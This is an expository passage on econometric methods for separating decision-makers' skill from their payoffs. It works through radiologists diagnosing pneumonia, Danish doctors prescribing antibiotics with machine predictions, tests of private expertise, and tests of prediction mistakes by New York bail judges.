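A radiologist may have read only a few hundred X-rays, so chance has a large effect on her recorded misses. When Chan and colleagues calculated error rates directly, 597 of the 3,199 radiologists had true positive rates above 100 percent, mainly because they had fewer recorded misses than the model predicts from new disease alone. For the main estimates, the researchers therefore assumed a particular form for the distribution of skill and payoffs across radiologists, estimated that distribution from everyone's data, and combined it with each radiologist's own record. This describes the whole group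 more reliably, but a hospital should be careful about using the results to judge one radiologist.

The average α is 0.85, ranging from 0.76 at the 10th percentile to 0.93 at the 90th. The average b is 6.71, but this estimate is much less precise. Its standard error is 1.69, so the average could plausibly be from about 3.4 to 10, which corresponds to action thresholds from 23 down to 9 percent.

To find out how much skill and payoffs each contribute to the differences between radiologists, Chan and colleagues simulated radiologists with the same skill (α) but different payoffs (b), and then the reverse. With equal skill, variation in diagnosis rates fell by 39 percent and variation in miss rates by 78 percent. With equal payoffs, variation in diagnosis rates fell by 29 percent, and variation in miss rates did not change significantly. The effects don't have to add up to 100 percent, because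 a radiologist's diagnosis rate depends on the combination of skill and payoffs. Differences in skill are the main reason why some radiologists miss more cases, which an analyst who assumed that only payoffs differ would overlook.

More skilled radiologists tend to be older and to specialize more in chest X-rays. They spend more time on their reports but write shorter ones, which suggests that effort is part of skill. The rank of their medical school has little to do with their skill.

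### Common thresholds, training and second readers

Chan and colleagues used the model to simulate several policies. They calculated the percentage of the total harm from errors that each policy would remove, counting a miss as 6.71 times as harmful as a false alarm.

| Policy | Harm removed | Missed cases per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present practice | 0 | 9.9 | 64.7 |
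| Same diagnosis rate for everyone | −0.2% | 10.2 | 62.8 |
| Same action threshold for everyone | 0.4% | 9.8 | 64.8 |
| Raise the least skilled to the 25th percentile | 5.9% | 8.9 | 63.2 |
| Raise everyone below the median to the median | 14.4% | 7.8 | 59.6 |
| Raise everyone below the 75th percentile to it | 26.5% | 6.4 | 53.5 |
| Two radiologists for each X-ray | 34.8% | 5.5 | 48.3 |

The second policy in the table, which Chan and colleagues call a fixed threshold, applies the same cutoff to every radiologist's signal, so all radiologists diagnose the same share of patients. This is not a common action threshold in the sense used here. Less skilled radiologists then miss too many cases. The estimated effect is slightly harmful, but with a standard error of 1.5 percentage points it can't be distinguished from zero. The estimate does make a gain of more than about 3 percent unlikely. A health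 authority that wrongly believed all radiologists were equally skilled would expect a modest benefit from this policy.

A common action threshold, with every radiologist diagnosing pneumonia when a patient's chance of having it is above 13 percent, would avoid that problem. But it would also have little effect, because most radiologists' thresholds are already close to 13 percent.

These results depend on using the average radiologist's own b as the social weight. An authority more worried about antibiotic resistance might treat a miss as only two or three times as bad as a false alarm. It would then consider the usual threshold too low, and raising it could do more good than training. In Chan and colleagues' simulations, the threshold policy does better than raising the least skilled radiologists to the 25th percentile of skill only if the social weight is very different from the radiologists'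 own.

Having two radiologists read each X-ray helps much more because it improves the information behind every decision. In the model, two average radiologists with independent errors have a combined α of about 0.92, which is higher than that of three quarters of individual radiologists. About 24 of every 1,000 patients would get a different decision, although the total number of diagnoses would fall by only 12. Chan and colleagues consider the 35 percent an upper bound because radiologists at the same hospital may make similar mistakes. A machine prediction could serve as the second reader, but it would also help less if it made mistakes similar to the radiologist's.

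### How much depends on the assumptions

Finding a positive slope requires no assumption about the distribution of the signals, but estimating payoffs does. The average radiologist in the earlier table diagnoses 110 of 1,000 patients and misses 10 cases. Under Chan and colleagues' model, her b is 6.7. The model used earlier for Doctors A, B and C also assumes normal signals, but with separate distributions for patients with and without the disease. Under that model, the same error rates imply a b of 9.3, so her estimated threshold is 10 percent instead of 13.

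Prevalence has an even larger effect. In the model used for the three doctors, her b would be about 6 if pneumonia affected 7.4 percent of patients and more than 30 if it affected 1.5 percent. We can safely conclude that radiologists consider a miss worse than a false alarm, but the figure of 6.71 depends heavily on the model.

The model also assumes that one radiologist's information is better than another's at every threshold. This can be false, as it was for the two parts of the urine dipstick, each of which was better for some doctors. One radiologist might be better at recognizing obvious pneumonia, and another at telling doubtful cases apart. Their curves would then cross, and a single α would describe each radiologist only near her present threshold. The conclusion that their skills differ would still hold, because the slope test requires only that equally skilled radiologists share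 a curve on which both rates rise. But predictions of what would happen if they changed their thresholds could be wrong.

The model uses the same b for every missed case, although missing a severe pneumonia is worse than missing a mild one. Chan and colleagues show that when the harm from a miss rises with severity, a radiologist still behaves as if she had a single b. However, this apparent b is higher for less skilled radiologists, even if everyone's real payoffs are identical. In the data, less skilled radiologists seem slightly more averse to misses, so part of that difference may not reflect preferences. A radiologist who misjudges her own skill can also appear to have unusual payoffs.

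Chan and colleagues tested whether the sorting of patients could explain the positive slope by predicting each patient's chance of being missed from her recorded characteristics alone. The slope of these predicted misses on diagnosis rates was 0.096 across all stations, so radiologists who diagnosed more did have somewhat riskier patients. At the 44 balanced stations, the slope for predicted misses was only 0.019, yet the slope for actual misses was larger than it was across all stations. Sorting on unrecorded characteristics would have to be about 18 times as strong as sorting on recorded ones to bring the slope for actual misses at the balanced stations down to zero. This is possible but unlikely, since the recorded characteristics include vital signs, white blood cell counts and many previous illnesses.

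Missing return visits can bias the slope only if they are more common among some radiologists' patients than others'. That could happen if doctors hesitate to contradict older, respected radiologists, who tend to be more skilled. Those radiologists' misses would then be less likely to appear in the records, and they would look more skilled than they are. The earlier check based on hospital admissions also addresses this problem, because other parts of the radiology department usually examine admitted patients again, and the slope remained positive in that check.

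### Applying the method to other decisions

Chan and colleagues list three conditions for using their approach. Cases must reach decision-makers more or less at random, decision-makers must be trying to match each decision to the true state of the case, and that state must become visible after at least one of the two possible decisions. Bail meets the first and third conditions reasonably well. It meets the second if judges care only about the risk that the analyst measures, but a judge who is pursuing another goal could look unskilled if the analyst omits that goal from her payoffs.

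Skill also seems to vary among bail judges. According to Chan and colleagues, the judges who release the most defendants have slightly lower crime rates among their defendants than judges who release fewer. If all judges ranked defendants the same way, releasing more of them could not reduce crime committed on bail. The more lenient judges may be better at recognizing who is dangerous.

Ribers and Ullrich adapted the argument to Danish antibiotic prescribing. They don't need random assignment, because they have a laboratory result for every patient.

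They also split skill into two parts, which matters for judging whether a prediction would help. A radiologist's α measures how much she knows, but not how much of that knowledge is also in an algorithm's data.

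## Separating what the algorithm knows from what only the human sees

Two general practitioners, Doctors F and G, each see 1,000 patients with a suspected urinary infection. Based on their records, 500 of each doctor's patients are at low risk and 500 are at high risk. In the low-risk group, 20 percent have an infection, compared with 60 percent in the high-risk group. Doctor F knows the records perfectly but learns nothing from examining patients, so she treats everyone at high risk and nobody else. Doctor G never looks at the records but is good at examining patients. She treats 75 percent of infected patients and a third of uninfected ones in each risk group.

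| Patients treated | Doctor F | Doctor G | Doctor G with a prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk, infected (100) | 0 | 75 | 42 |
| Low risk, uninfected (400) | 0 | 133 | 37 |
| High risk, infected (300) | 300 | 225 | 276 |
| High risk, uninfected (200) | 200 | 67 | 124 |
| All infected (400) | 300 | 300 | 318 |
| All uninfected (600) | 200 | 200 | 161 |

Both doctors treat 300 infected and 200 uninfected patients, so Chan and colleagues' model would assign them the same skill and payoffs. But a machine prediction that reveals each patient's risk group is useless to F, who already knows the group. The last column shows what G would do with the prediction, assuming her examination produces a normally distributed signal like those of Doctors A, B and C. Her action threshold stays at 37 percent, and she treats 18 more infected patients and 39 fewer uninfected ones.

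*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) derives general rules for people who combine information perfectly. A prediction never makes their decisions worse on average. It helps them more if it is more accurate, and less if it overlaps with what they already know or if they are more expert. Doctor B gains less than Doctor A because she is more expert, and F gains nothing because of the overlap.

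A doctor may not know how good a prediction is compared with her own information. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) show that she can still guarantee an improvement if the prediction's errors are negatively correlated with hers, meaning that it tends to err in the opposite direction.

### A model with two signals

Ribers and Ullrich extended Chan and colleagues' model to distinguish what a doctor gets from the records and what she learns in the consultation. The version described here is from their October 2023 discussion paper. In *Complementarities between algorithmic and human decision-making* (Quantitative Marketing and Economics), Ribers and Ullrich (2024) use the same laboratory data but do not estimate skill or payoffs, and refer to the discussion paper for those estimates.

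In the model, each patient has a type, τ, which summarizes her risk based on the records. Her probability of infection is Φ(τ), so a type of 0 means a 50 percent risk and a type of −0.84 means 20 percent. Types within a clinic are normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. On average across clinics, μ is −0.33 and σ is 0.50, which implies an infection rate of 38 percent, as in the data.

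The doctor has only an impression of τ, called u, which equals τ plus a random error. The standard deviation of that error, r, is the type noise. If r is zero, she knows everything the records can tell her, and if it is very large, she knows only what is normal for her clinic.

She also examines the patient, asks about symptoms and perhaps does a dipstick test. All of this goes into a separate signal, v, which has a mean of 1 for infected patients and 0 for uninfected ones. Its standard deviation, q, is the clinical noise. (Ribers and Ullrich write σξ for r and ση for q.)

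The doctor combines these pieces of information using Bayes' rule. She starts with her estimate of the patient's type, which lies between the clinic's average and her own impression:

estimated type = μ + weight × (u − μ), where weight = σ² / (σ² + r²).

Since this estimate is uncertain, her starting probability of infection is

Φ[estimated type / √(1 + weight × r²)].

The clinical signal then changes the odds:

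final odds = starting odds × exp[(2v − 1) / (2q²)].

She prescribes if the resulting probability is greater than c, her action threshold.

For example, suppose a patient in the average clinic has a type of 0.25, or a 60 percent risk, and three doctors happen to form a correct impression of it. A doctor with no type noise starts at 60 percent. One with a type noise of 0.50 trusts her impression only half as much and starts at 48 percent. One with a type noise of 3.01 starts at 39 percent, barely above the clinic's average. The examination then points slightly away from infection, with a v of 0.3. If all three have a clinical noise of 1.28, their probabilities fall to 57, 45 and 36 percent. With a c of 0.43, the first two prescribe and the third waits.

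### Telling the two kinds of noise apart

A doctor's true and false positive rates are only two numbers, too few to find r, q and c. The additional information comes from how treatment varies with both predicted risk and infection status. Doctor F treats infected and uninfected patients equally often when their predicted risk is the same, while doctor G treats high-risk and low-risk patients equally often when their infection status is the same.

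The next table shows how this works in the model. Both doctors practice in the average clinic and have a clinical noise of 1.28 and a c of 0.43.

| Share of patients treated | Ignores the records | Knows each type exactly |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent risk, infected | 56% | 15% |
| 20 percent risk, uninfected | 26% | 4% |
| 60 percent risk, infected | 56% | 90% |
| 60 percent risk, uninfected | 26% | 69% |

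The gap between infected and uninfected patients with the same predicted risk reveals the clinical noise. The increase in prescribing from low-risk to high-risk patients reveals the type noise. (Ribers and Ullrich write at one point that more type noise makes this increase steeper, but in their model it makes it flatter.)

The two noise levels determine the doctor's ROC curve, and her position on the curve gives c. She would always prescribe if c were 0 and never if it were 1.

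This argument also requires knowing each clinic's patient mix. Danish patients go to a practice near their home, so one doctor may have many more high-risk patients than another. Their error rates will then differ even if the two doctors have the same skill and payoffs. Chan and colleagues avoided this problem by using quasi-random assignment. Ribers and Ullrich instead use the machine predictions to estimate μ and σ for each clinic.

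### From machine predictions to estimates

The analyst first needs a good prediction of each patient's test result. Ribers and Ullrich used XGBoost, an algorithm that combines many small decision trees, and its predictions had an area under the curve of 0.725. In the 2024 article, which covers more clinics, the algorithm used 1,557 characteristics, including the patient's age, earlier antibiotics and test results, income, and the medical history of other people in the household, and the area under the curve was 0.721. A simpler method based on logistic regression reached 0.707.

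Predictions that rank patients well may still be too high or too low at a particular clinic. For example, half of the patients with a predicted risk of 40 percent might turn out to have an infection there. Ribers and Ullrich therefore recalibrated the predictions for each clinic by running a logistic regression of the test results on the predictions. This gives a formula for converting a prediction into that clinic's actual infection rate. They then converted the corrected risks into types and calculated the mean and standard deviation.

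With recalibration, the algorithm only has to rank patients correctly, not get their exact risks right. But the average clinic has just 211 consultations, so chance can affect the recalibration, and any error carries over into the estimated types.

The last step is to estimate r, q and c for each clinic separately. Given the doctor's impression u, the model implies a lowest clinical signal at which she would prescribe:

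cutoff = 1/2 − q² × ln[starting odds × (1 − c) / c].

She prescribes with probability Φ[(1 − cutoff)/q] if the patient is infected and Φ(−cutoff/q) if not. Nobody recorded her impression, so the analyst averages these probabilities over all the impressions she might have formed of a patient of that type. The estimates are the values of r, q and c that make the clinic's actual prescriptions most likely.

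Ribers and Ullrich estimated each clinic separately, so they did not have to assume that skill or payoffs follow any particular distribution across doctors. The disadvantage is that the average clinic has only about 80 infected patients, which is a small sample for estimating how prescribing to them varies with predicted risk.

### How much doctors seem to use the records

Across the 175 clinics, type noise averages 3.01 (standard deviation 3.64), clinical noise averages 1.28 (0.86) and c averages 0.43 (0.10). Ribers and Ullrich conclude that doctors rely more on what they learn in the consultation than on the patient's recorded characteristics.

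The difference is larger than it looks from the numbers 3.01 and 1.28, because the two signals have different scales. Infected and uninfected patients are 1 unit apart on the clinical scale, but the standard deviation of types within a clinic is only about 0.50. A doctor with a type noise of 3.01 therefore gives her own impression of the patient's type a weight of 3 percent.

A doctor who uses only the clinical signal is ignoring a lot of information. In the average clinic, knowing every patient's type exactly would give an area under the curve of about 0.71, and a clinical signal with a noise of 1.28 gives almost the same area. She therefore has roughly as much to gain from the records as she already gets from the consultation.

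In 21 percent of clinics, the type noise is above 5, and Ribers and Ullrich say that these doctors do not seem to make particular use of the recorded information. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary. In the average clinic, the weight on the doctor's impression is 20 percent at a type noise of 1, 6 percent at 2 and 1 percent at 5, so some doctors below the cutoff may hardly use the records either. Prescribing would look almost the same at a type noise of 5 as at 50, so such values are hard to tell apart in the data, and a few very high estimates may have raised the average a lot.

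The estimates also depend on how the analyst handles the predictions. In the 2020 version of the study, Ribers and Ullrich assumed that the predictions were unbiased instead of recalibrating them. They estimated an average c of 0.56 and found that over a third of doctors did not use the recorded information.

A doctor can have high type noise without being careless, because the algorithm's data include things she may not have on her screen, such as hospital stays of the patient's relatives. It is also unclear which doctors are better at examining patients. Among 107 clinics with data on their staff, those with older doctors had more clinical noise and those that did more dipstick tests had less, but both 95 percent confidence intervals include zero.

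### Adding the doctor's choice as a predictor

A simpler way to check for private information is to give the algorithm the doctor's own decision as an extra predictor and see whether its predictions improve. When Ribers and Ullrich did this, the area under the curve rose from 0.725 to 0.79. The doctors' decisions therefore contain information about infections that the algorithm did not get from the records. The decisions can't have influenced the test results, because the doctor takes the urine sample before treatment starts.

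But the increase doesn't measure how much private information doctors have, because the algorithm is given only their decisions to treat or not. Doctor A treats 60 percent of infected patients and 25 percent of the others. Predicting infection from her decisions alone gives an area under the curve of 0.675. A doctor with the same skill but a much lower action threshold might treat 95 percent of infected patients and 76 percent of the others, which would give an area of only 0.59. If she treated everyone, her decisions would be useless for predicting infection, however much she knew.

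In the 2024 article, Ribers and Ullrich try to measure private information without a model. For each patient, they subtract the doctor's error from the algorithm's error. The doctor's error is 0 if her decision matches the test result and 1 if it doesn't. The algorithm's error is the distance between its predicted probability and the result. By this measure, doctors have the most private information about patients with intermediate risk. Doctors also use dipsticks and microscopes most often for these patients, and the difference in infection rates between treated and untreated patients is largest in this range.

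These patterns support the idea that quick tests are an important source of private information. The measure is harder to interpret, because it can be positive even for a doctor who has no private information. Suppose a doctor knows only the algorithm's predictions and treats everyone with a predicted risk of 90 percent. She is wrong about 10 percent of them. The algorithm's average error is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so she appears to have an advantage of 0.08. A doctor whose error rate is the same at every risk level would also appear to have a larger advantage at a risk of 50 percent than at 10 percent, simply because the algorithm is less certain at 50 percent.

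### Testing for expertise beyond the algorithm's data

Adding the doctor's decision can also improve a prediction if the algorithm uses the records poorly. In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) developed a test that does not depend on any particular algorithm. Their null hypothesis is that among people with the same recorded characteristics, the expert's decision is unrelated to the outcome. If the data contradict this, no algorithm that uses only those characteristics can capture everything the expert knows.

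The test pairs patients whose recorded characteristics are identical, or as close as possible. The analyst tosses a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap the doctor's two decisions, counts the errors in the resulting data, and repeats the process many times. If the doctor has no private information, the swapped decisions should do about as well as the real ones. If the real decisions are almost always better, the doctor must be using information that the records lack.

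Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors admitted 86 percent of them to hospital, although only about 42 percent of all the patients later needed urgent treatment, died within 30 days, or returned to hospital within 30 days of being sent home. A standard risk score based on nine characteristics did at least as well as the doctors. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have admitted 98 percent of the patients who needed it, compared with the doctors' 99 percent, and sent home 33 percent of the others, compared with the doctors' 24 percent.

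Even so, the doctors knew things that the nine characteristics did not capture. In 44 of 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the decisions would have changed the number of errors. In 42 of these 44, the doctors had admitted the patient who needed it and sent the other one home. The probability of such a result by chance is below 0.001.

The result doesn't depend on how much worse one error is than the other, because any swap that changes the number of errors adds or removes one of each kind. But payoffs affect how much evidence the test provides. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were informative, partly because the doctors admitted almost everyone. If they had admitted every patient, the test could not have detected any private information.

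A decision can also create the outcome that seems to justify it. If two patients have the same bleeding, the one admitted to hospital might get urgent treatment, while the one sent home recovers and counts as not having needed it. Alur and colleagues consider this a general limitation of their test. The problem is smaller in these hospitals because a specialist, not the emergency doctor who admitted the patient, usually decides on the urgent treatment.

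The test works best with a short list of characteristics, since hardly any two patients would match on all 1,557 in the Danish data. The analyst can instead pair patients with the same predicted risk, but this only shows whether the doctor adds information to that particular prediction.

Later work measures the value of private information, rather than only detecting it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) provides a framework and software for calculating how much information humans and AI systems can add to each other. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) compares the best results possible with the algorithm's data alone and with the human decisions added. It also measures what the algorithm's data add to the human decisions, which is closer to what a health authority wants to know. In an example with chest X-rays and simulated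 biopsy decisions, the data added a lot, but explanations of the AI's predictions added little by themselves.

These methods still rely on data about the decisions people made, which don't capture everything those people knew. To predict what a doctor would do with new information, the analyst needs a model like Ribers and Ullrich's and has to accept its assumptions.

### Where the model could go wrong

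The model assumes that the errors in a doctor's two signals are independent. For example, how well she reads a dipstick is unrelated to how well she knows that older women have more infections. This is plausible, but the model also assumes that her clinical signal is equally accurate for all her patients. The 2024 article casts doubt on this, since doctors do more quick tests on patients with intermediate risk. This testing pattern also suggests that doctors have at least a rough idea of who these patients are, which fits poorly with the claim that they hardly use the records.

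The boundary between recorded and private information also depends on the algorithm. If a doctor notices a pattern in the records that the algorithm misses, her prescribing will follow actual infections more closely than the predicted risk, and her use of the pattern will count as clinical skill. Different algorithms performed about equally well on the Danish data, so this may be a minor problem there. An algorithm that also used notes about symptoms would probably move the boundary much further.

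Doctors in the model know their own skill and patient mix. If a doctor overestimates how common infections are, as Doctor A did earlier, her c will look lower than it is. If she is overconfident, believing that her clinical noise is 1 when it is 1.28, she gives too much weight to the examination and too little to the clinic's average. In the average clinic, if she ignores the records, a true c of 0.20 would then look like 0.26 and a true c of 0.43 would look like 0.41, both closer to the infection rate of 38 percent.

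Doctors may also combine signals badly. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, some doctors saw both a dipstick result and an AI prediction that already included it. They changed their beliefs almost as much as if the two had been independent. Or a doctor may know what is in the records but give it too little weight. She would then prescribe much like a doctor who had never read them, but a prediction based on the same records might not help her, because she might give it too little weight too.

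The estimated clinical noise also depends on how hard the patients are to diagnose. The model sets the distance between infected and uninfected patients at 1 in every clinic, and the data determine only the ratio of the noise to that distance. A doctor whose infected and uninfected patients are twice as far apart will therefore seem to have half as much clinical noise as an equally skilled colleague. This makes the Danish data better for forecasting than for ranking doctors.

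A more serious problem is that c is the same for all of a doctor's patients. Recent antibiotic use and earlier resistant infections are among the algorithm's most important predictors. A doctor might know that a patient with this history is likely to have an infection, but prefer to wait for the laboratory result to find out which antibiotic will work. If she often does this, her prescribing will rise less with predicted risk, and she will seem to ignore records that she is using. If she treats older patients more readily because an untreated infection is more dangerous for them, she might seem to know more about their risk than she does. To rule out such explanations, an analyst has to specify which patient characteristics may affect a doctor's payoffs and which may not.

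## Testing for prediction mistakes without fixing the form of payoffs or information

Chan and colleagues, like Ribers and Ullrich, assume that signals are normally distributed and that each doctor has the same payoffs for all her patients. An analyst who distrusts these assumptions can use Rambachan's method (*Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2024). She specifies which recorded characteristics may affect payoffs, and otherwise lets payoffs and private information take almost any form. She then tests whether any such payoffs and information could justify a person's decisions. The method doesn't measure the person's skill.

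### What counts as a mistake

A judge has to decide whether to jail a defendant before trial. Rambachan divides the defendant's recorded characteristics into two sets. Those in the first set, x0, may affect how bad the judge considers each kind of error. For example, she may be more reluctant to jail young people. Those in the second set, x1, and her private information may affect only her estimate of the risk that the defendant will miss court.

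Her decisions are consistent with accurate beliefs if there are payoffs and private information that meet three conditions:

- Each decision has the lowest expected cost, given what she knows.
- What she knows about the outcome comes only from the recorded characteristics and her private information.
- The explanation fits the data. For every group of defendants with the same characteristics, it has to imply the actual release rate, the actual behavior of those released, and a rate of missed court dates among those jailed that the analyst considers possible.

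A systematic prediction mistake is a pattern of decisions for which no such payoffs and private information exist. The third condition requires the judge's beliefs to be accurate on average within each group, so she can be wrong about many individual defendants without making a systematic mistake.

What counts as a prediction mistake depends on what the analyst assumes. If she lets more characteristics affect payoffs, or allows a wider range of values for the missing outcomes, fewer patterns count as mistakes.

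### Two explanations that always work

Suppose an algorithm sorts defendants into a low-risk and a high-risk group, and Judge J sees 1,000 from each. She jails 200 of the low-risk defendants and 500 of the high-risk ones. Of those she releases, 8 percent of the low-risk defendants and 40 percent of the high-risk ones miss court. It seems odd to jail 200 people from the safer group while releasing 500 from the riskier one.

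One possible explanation is that her payoffs differ between the groups. If the low-risk defendants face more serious charges, she might jail them whenever their risk is above 10 percent, but jail the high-risk defendants only when it is above 45 percent.

Private information could also explain her decisions. She may have learned something in court that made her certain that all 200 low-risk defendants she jailed would have fled. She could then have a threshold of 45 percent for everyone. We can't rule this out from her records, because they don't contain outcomes for the people she jailed.

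Rambachan proves that explanations like these can fit any pattern of decisions. If every characteristic may affect payoffs, each group can have its own threshold, between the risk of the people released and the risk of those jailed. Such a threshold exists unless the analyst's assumptions imply that the jailed defendants in some group were less risky than the released ones. If the missing outcomes can take any value, the judge may have had perfect information about the people she jailed, and assuming that her payoffs are the same for everyone doesn't help detect mistakes.

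To find mistakes, an analyst therefore needs both an exclusion restriction on payoffs and a limit on the missing outcomes, even if the algorithm predicts exactly the outcome the judge cares about.

### The test

Suppose Judge J has the same payoffs for both groups, and a more lenient judge sees a similar mix of defendants. The lenient judge releases 970 of 1,000 low-risk defendants, and 86 of them miss court. By the same reasoning as in the earlier bail example, at most 52 of the 200 low-risk defendants Judge J jailed would have missed court (86 + 30 − 64), or 26 percent.

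A judge with a threshold t releases people whose risk, given everything she knows, is at most t, and jails people whose risk is at least t. The average risk is then at most t in every group of released defendants and at least t in every group of jailed ones. So among defendants with the same x0, the rate of missed court dates in any released group can't be higher than the highest possible rate in any jailed group. In symbols, for every x0,

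max μ1(x0, x1) ≤ min μ̄0(x0, x1).

Here μ1 is the rate among released defendants, μ̄0 is the highest possible rate among jailed ones, and the maximum and minimum are over all values of x1.

The table shows the test results for Judge J and for Judge H, who jails the same numbers of people but chooses better in the high-risk group. In that group, the lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 360 of those released miss court.

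| | Judge H | Judge J |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk, released: missed court | 8% | 8% |
| High-risk, released: missed court | 20% | 40% |
| Low-risk, jailed: highest possible rate | 26% | 26% |
| High-risk, jailed: highest possible rate | 72% | 52% |
| Highest rate among released groups | 20% | 40% |
| Lowest limit among jailed groups | 26% | 26% |
| Result | Passes | Fails |

Judge H's decisions are consistent with any threshold between 20 and 26 percent, but no single threshold can explain Judge J's. If she jailed 100 randomly chosen people from the high-risk group she now releases, she would prevent about 40 missed court dates. If she then released 100 of the low-risk people she now jails, at most about 26 of them would miss court. She could therefore jail the same number of people and have at least 14 fewer missed court dates, whatever she thinks about the relative harm of the two errors.

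If the inequality holds, there is always an explanation without mistakes. The analyst can suppose that the judge's private information simply divides each group into people to jail and people to release, with average risks on the right sides of the threshold. With the same data and assumptions, no other test could therefore find a mistake that this one overlooks. (This result is for payoffs that attach a cost to each kind of error, as all the payoffs considered so far do.)

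Passing the test is weak evidence that a judge predicts well. The lenient judge in the example would pass no matter how she chose whom to jail, because other judges' cases don't show that any of the people she jailed would have come to court.

### Which characteristics may affect payoffs

Rambachan suggests three ways to choose the exclusion restriction. An analyst can follow earlier research. Studies of medical testing usually assume that a doctor's payoffs are the same for all patients, while bail studies often let payoffs depend on race, age or the charge. The analyst can also base the restriction on the law or on social norms about what should matter, or try several restrictions and report how the results change.

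Inferring what people want from legal rules is risky. A judge who secretly dislikes a certain kind of defendant may fail the test even if she predicts everyone's risk accurately. A risk score would not remove her dislike, though the court might still want to change her decisions.

The judge in the earlier example who avoided jailing parents knew every defendant's exact risk, but she would also fail the test if x0 left out parenthood, because she released parents with a 40 percent risk and jailed other people with a 25 percent risk. If x0 includes parenthood, she passes, because she jailed no parents and released only the lowest-risk non-parents.

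The problem is harder if nobody recorded which defendants were parents. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, warn that an unrecorded family circumstance could make the test's result wrong if it made defendants more likely to miss court and the judge more reluctant to jail them.

The circumstance doesn't have to be related to risk. Suppose half of all defendants are married, and marriage has no effect on the risk of missing court. A judge jails unmarried people above a risk of 10 percent and married people above 50 percent. The two recorded groups have risks of 20 and 40 percent. She jails every unmarried defendant and releases every married one, so the defendants she releases from the high-risk group are more likely to miss court than those she jails from the low-risk group would have been. She fails the test although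 her predictions are perfect. A judge whose threshold changes with her mood could fail for the same reason.

A failure is therefore evidence that the judge's beliefs are inaccurate or that the exclusion restriction is wrong. The evidence for inaccurate beliefs is stronger if the judge still fails when the analyst lets payoffs depend on more characteristics, but the analyst can only do this with recorded characteristics.

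### Judges in New York

Rambachan and Ludwig applied the test to the New York bail data that Kleinberg and colleagues had used. They tested the 25 judges with the most cases, who each heard at least 5,000 and together heard 243,118. Unlike Kleinberg and colleagues, they tested each judge separately, so the test allowed judges to differ in their payoffs and private information.

Dividing defendants by every recorded characteristic would have produced 134,062 groups with about four cases each. Rambachan and Ludwig instead trained an algorithm on defendants whom other judges had released, and used its predictions to sort defendants into ten groups by risk. They did this separately for each category of defendants for whom payoffs might differ, such as young Black defendants. The predictions had an area under the curve of 0.69. If a judge's decisions fail the test with these broad groups, they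 would also fail with finer ones, given enough data, but averaging within broad groups may hide some mistakes.

They used the most lenient fifth of judges to limit the missing outcomes, then compared released defendants in the riskier half with jailed defendants in the safer half.

| Payoffs may depend on | Judges who fail | After correcting for multiple tests |
|---|---|---|
| No characteristics | 48% | 24% |
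| Race | 48% | 24% |
| Race and age | 48% | 20% |
| Race and felony charge | 56% | 32% |

Testing 25 judges at the 5 percent level could produce one or two failures by chance, so the last column applies a stricter standard. The main finding, that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes, comes from the lowest figure in that column. The 20 percent means at least 5 of the 25 busiest judges, not a fifth of all judges in the city. The abstract of the 2024 journal version gives the same figure but refers to "misconduct risk", where the 2022 version referred to the risk of missing court.

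More judges fail the test when payoffs can depend on the felony charge, even though more freedom in payoffs should make the test easier to pass. This is probably because Rambachan and Ludwig also made new predictions and risk groups for each version, so the versions do not test exactly the same comparisons.

Judges might also care about crime. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted any missed court date or new arrest as misconduct, at least 64 percent of the judges failed. When they allowed separate costs for missed court dates, nonviolent crime and violent crime, at least 20 percent failed. Concern about violent crime is therefore unlikely to explain all the failures. Concern about a defendant's children could still explain them, because the data don't include family circumstances. The data also end in 2013, and New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019.

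### Where the mistakes are

For every judge who failed, the largest violation involved defendants in the safest or the riskiest fifth. Most of these violations were in cases with Black defendants. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the middle six of the ten risk groups, all 25 judges passed.

This doesn't prove that judges predict well in the middle. Defendants there have similar risks, so a judge could confuse them without violating the inequality. Suppose she releases people with a 17 percent risk and jails others with a 14 percent risk. If the data only show that the jailed group's risk is at most 25 percent, she passes the test. It is much easier to detect when a judge confuses groups with very different risks.

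Rambachan and Ludwig also calculated the smallest share of a judge's decisions that an analyst would have to set aside to explain the rest. For Judge J, that share is 50 percent, because setting aside either of her two groups would remove the conflict. Among the New York judges who failed before the correction for multiple tests, the median was 31 percent if payoffs could depend on race and age, and 24 percent if they could depend on race and a felony charge. These figures include everyone in the groups set aside, even defendants whom the judge treated sensibly, so they are not the share of decisions that were wrong.

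The analyst can also find out how a judge's beliefs are wrong. Rambachan compares the odds implied by the judge's beliefs with the true odds. Suppose the true risks in two groups are 80 and 20 percent, but a judge believes they are 67 and 33 percent. The true odds are 4 and 0.25, which differ by a factor of 16. Her believed odds are about 2 and 0.5, which differ by a factor of only 4. The ratio of her factor to the true one is 4/16, or 0.25. Because it is below 1, she underreacts to the difference between the groups. A ratio above 1 would mean that she overreacts.

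Nobody asked the judges for their beliefs, so Rambachan infers this ratio from their decisions. Judge J acts as if her threshold were between 8 and 26 percent for low-risk defendants and between 40 and 52 percent for high-risk ones. If her payoffs are the same for both, the difference must come from her beliefs. The thresholds are closest at 26 and 40 percent, which correspond to odds of 0.35 and 0.67. Her ratio is therefore at most 0.35/0.67, or about 0.53, so she underreacts. This calculation assumes that she misjudges the risk of each group but interprets her private information correctly.

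For the New York judges who failed the test, Rambachan compared the riskiest tenth of defendants with the safest tenth. Wherever the data were informative, the ratio was below 1, meaning the judges acted as if the riskiest defendants were less risky, relative to the safest, than they were. Some judges may not have paid enough attention to the records, but the test can't show why they underreacted.

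People in other jobs can make the opposite error. *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* studies officers in England and Wales who predict whether serious abuse will happen again. Their predictions were poor, in some cases worse than chance, and showed signs of overreaction. A training course based on the New York results might therefore make these officers' predictions worse.

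### Replacing judges in some cases or all of them

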